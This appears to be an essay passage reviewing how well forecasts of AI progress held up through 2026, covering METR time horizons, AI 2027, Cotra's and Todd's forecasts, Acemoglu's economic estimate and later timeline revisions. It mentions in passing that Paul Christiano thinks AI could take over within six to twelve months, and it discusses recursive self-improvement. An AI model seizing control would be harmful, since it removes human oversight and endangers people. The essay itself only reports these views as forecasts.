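The forecasters scored their own predictions, and the result depends on how they combined the measures. Averaging over individual predictions rather than categories would have given 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put progress at 70% to 90% of the pace AI 2027 predicted. If that is right, AI 2027 was too fast but much closer than most of its critics expected. Naam disagrees because most of these measures don't cover real jobs. Naam calculates that the original scenario implies task horizons at 80% success that are 111 times as long as those for real work at OpenAI. The scenario's most dramatic claims concern 2027, so nobody can score them yet.

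### Reading too much into GPT-5

One curve in a chart published with AI 2027 showed models' 80% time horizon reaching four hours by the end of 2025. In August 2025, METR estimated GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes. One reader called this strong evidence against accelerating horizons and doubted that any model that year would have a horizon eight times as long as GPT-5's.

The narrow forecast was right. The published curve was wrong partly because of a graphing error. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress had run at 0.66 times the pace of that curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of their original model. The reader had therefore refuted a curve that did not represent the model.

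Later results counted against the broader conclusion. In April 2026, eight months after GPT-5, the 80% horizon passed three hours, about seven times GPT-5's. METR changed its tasks in between, which raised its estimate of GPT-5's 50% horizon by 55%. If GPT-5's 80% horizon rose by the same proportion, to 39 minutes, the increase was 4.6-fold and the doubling time was 3.6 months, about half the long-run figure. One disappointing model could show that growth was slower than the most aggressive curve, but it was very weak evidence about whether growth was speeding up.

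### Forecasts that were too low

Ajeya Cotra, by contrast, underestimated progress in January 2026. The best measured 50% horizon was then about five hours, and her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published in March, Cotra (2026) abandoned her forecast and guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by December.

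The forecast had not strictly failed, because its deadline was still nearly ten months away. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was also very uncertain, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. But Cotra was probably right to abandon the forecast. Starting from 12 hours, the horizon would have to take ten months to double to be only 24 hours by December. Even from 5.3 hours, doubling every 3.6 months would take it to about 36 hours. There may never be an exact score, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

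Cotra also suggested that agents that reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any size, with some copies dividing up the work and others doing the pieces. A project that takes months may be little more than many jobs of a week or two joined together, so several people can share it, unlike a one-hour debugging job in which each step depends on the last. Extra copies would then become useful once agents reached a particular level of competence, which would fit the threshold explanation. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

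*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts by superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events), AI experts, company leaders and the public. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd suggests that what leaders expected within six months mostly happened within six to 18 months.

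| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% task horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
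| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts were higher than most people's on both benchmarks, so the typical error was even larger. One cause was that progress had sped up in 2024 and forecasters didn't know whether the faster pace would last. Todd assumed a rate between the old and new ones, but the faster pace continued.

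The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was about 2054 for AI solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. AI solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had predicted something similar in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had called his prediction "pure fantasy".

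Of the quantities forecast in the table, only revenue measures what people will pay. Even AI 2027 forecast too little, at $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for leading AI companies at the end of 2026, however, now looks optimistic. Customers are evidently getting something they value, or expect to, but we can't tell from revenue alone why they are paying more. Spending could rise because models improved, as the multiplier explanation predicts, because companies found uses for abilities that models already had, or both. Some of the money also pays for trials that will produce nothing useful.

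### Acemoglu's estimate of economic effect

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, published the best-known low estimate of AI's economic effect in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied the share of tasks that AI would affect by the average cost saving on those tasks. He estimated that about 20% of the economy's tasks were exposed to AI and that about 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks, could be profitably automated within ten years. An average cost saving of 14.4% on these tasks would raise productivity by about 0.66% over the decade.

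Acemoglu's forecast runs to 2034. The effect it predicts, less than 0.07% a year, is also far too small to see in national statistics, so the absence of a boom is consistent with his figure but equally consistent with one several times as large.

We can check the inputs to Acemoglu's forecast before its ten years are up. The saving came from experiments with early chatbots and writing tools, and the 23% came from a study of computer vision, not language models. All three inputs could rise as models improve, and because the formula multiplies them, doubling each would raise the result eightfold, to about 5.3%. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expected a 1.4% gain in three years. That is also a forecast, and it is for output per worker, which normally rises more than Acemoglu's measure. But if even half of that gain occurs, his ten-year total will soon look low.

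Acemoglu's method is a multiplier with model competence held close to its 2023 level. Its weakness is that it largely leaves out the strong models that came later. Auto-GPT's fans erred in the opposite direction by treating a weak model as if it were strong.

### The revisions of November 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has changed its forecast dates several times. Its main milestone is an *automated coder*, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. At the start of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone was late 2029. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April it was mid-2028. By August he had moved it to November 2027.

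A simple version of their method shows how a few months' evidence can move such dates by years. Suppose AI makes programmers *u* times as fast today, and the excess over 1 doubles every *d* months. The speedup will reach a target of *U* after *d* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1)) months. In August, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current speedup of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20, which gives 21 months, or May 2028. With his other estimates unchanged, a doubling time of 3.5 months would give November 2027, and a current speedup of 1.2 would give May 2029. METR's trial had given speedups as low as 1.04, while Anthropic's staff had estimated 4.

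On November 10, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. A company with such a system and no human researchers would do better than one with the world's best researchers and no AI. Before this update, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance that one would arrive before 2029. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

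They calculate from METR's figures that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Progress had therefore gone from behind the scenario to ahead of it within three months, although the earlier grades covered many measures and this one covers a single company. In August, even the most aggressive version of their own model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4%.

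Such a surprise is a reason to doubt the measurement as well as the model. Suppose the 4% was sound, and METR would produce an estimate this high 80% of the time if the speedup were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. Then the chance that the speedup is real would be only 25%. If METR would make that mistake only 2% of the time, the chance would be about 63%. Lifland and colleagues also had other evidence and good reason to distrust their model, but they could not find where it had gone wrong. Their other methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Most of those methods use data from Anthropic, so their broad agreement could reflect a shared error.

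Three days later, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel greatly shortened his forecast. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. His reasons include METR's assessment and the growing share of Anthropic's research work that Claude "leads", which by the company's count rose from under 1% in February to more than 26% in August.

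Patel's main argument rests on AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Ord has objected that AI can prove things but shows little sign of asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters less for AI research, where companies want methods that make training cheaper and care little about theory. A model that keeps combining known ideas and testing the results could find many such methods. However, testing a training method can take a great deal of computing power, while checking a proof takes almost none, which weakens the comparison with mathematics.

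In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still argues that models lack basic abilities to learn and that this limits their usefulness at work. In his view, most jobs have a threshold of ability that today's models have not yet passed, but rapid progress in AI research could carry them past it.

Others changed their forecasts less. In a debate that Patel hosted on November 27, Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Even Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will beat any video game on the Steam store and fold laundry with robots at roughly human speed. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano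 now thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months. Christiano had previously argued that progress would be continuous, not that it would be slow.

### Is there a pattern in the errors?

| Prediction | Deadline | Result by December 2026 | Explanation it relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2022: hundreds of millions of copies once AI matches people | None (conditional) | Condition not yet met | Threshold |
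| Steinhardt, 2023: superhuman theorem-proving, 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months | 2030 | Theorem-proving early, the rest open | Multiplier |
| Auto-GPT's enthusiasts, 2023: GPT-4 can work alone | None | Failed with GPT-4 | Too-early |
| Suleyman, 2023: AI creates and sells products by itself | 2025 | Missed | Threshold, soon passed |
| Acemoglu, 2024: productivity up 0.66% | 2034 | Open | Multiplier, with competence nearly fixed |
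| Altman, January 2025: agents may change companies' output | End of 2025 | Partly true in software | Threshold, soon passed |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed, except in a few companies | Multiplier, with fast adoption |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025: the AI 2027 scenario | End of 2027 | 70% to 90% of predicted pace by August 2026 | Threshold |
| Reader of the GPT-5 result, August 2025: no eightfold rise in horizon that year | End of 2025 | Correct | None |
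| Cotra, January 2026: 24-hour horizon | End of 2026 | Almost certainly too low | None |

Most predictions that cheap models would start working alone within a year or two were too early, while most forecasts of benchmark scores and time horizons underestimated progress. AI 2027 and a 2025 survey of forecasters were exceptions, as both overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. The survey predicted 88% for the end of 2025, and the actual score was 81%.

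Most forecasters also correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, even though models have scored far higher on tests than forecasters expected. Under a simple multiplier, the economic effects should have been somewhat larger than forecast too. The threshold and too-early explanations can both account for why they weren't, and so can Naam's view that competence at real work has grown much less than test scores. Revenue did exceed forecasts, as we would expect from a multiplier, but even $100 billion a year is only about a thousandth of the world economy.

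Part of the pattern comes from when people check the forecasts. Suppose 100 people each predict that AI will pass a different test in 2030. AI passes half of the tests in 2026 and the other half in 2034. Anyone scoring the forecasts at the end of 2026 would find 50 misses, all too slow, even though the forecasts were right on average. Similarly, the survey date of 2054 could only have been proved too slow by now. Forecasts with short deadlines have the opposite problem, because those that are too fast are visibly wrong within months.

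People also remember and repeat forecasts because they were bold. AI Forecast Ledger deliberately collects the "loudest public predictions" and counts four misses and one hit among the five it has settled. The misses include Geoffrey Hinton's warning that radiologists would soon be obsolete and Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Sceptics' bold claims have done no better where someone has checked. danluu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* examines a November 2024 talk in which Zitron called Meta a dying company. Meta's revenue rose 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026.

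Forecasting panels are better evidence, because they record everyone's answers before anyone knows the outcomes. Todd made five formal forecasts on one such panel. Three fell within the stated range and two were much too low. But these results aren't independent either. Reasoning models and large-scale reinforcement learning raised scores in mathematics, programming and long tasks at about the same time, so a forecaster who missed that one change would have guessed too low on all three.

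Steinhardt's 2023 essay suggests that people underestimate competence in particular because they look at the current model and add whatever improvement feels reasonable. They would do better to measure the recent rate of progress and extend it. The same habit could explain the excitement over Auto-GPT. People who had just seen GPT-4 write a good plan found it reasonable that it could also carry one out. Both mistakes came from judging by how able the current model seemed, and had little to do with its speed or price.
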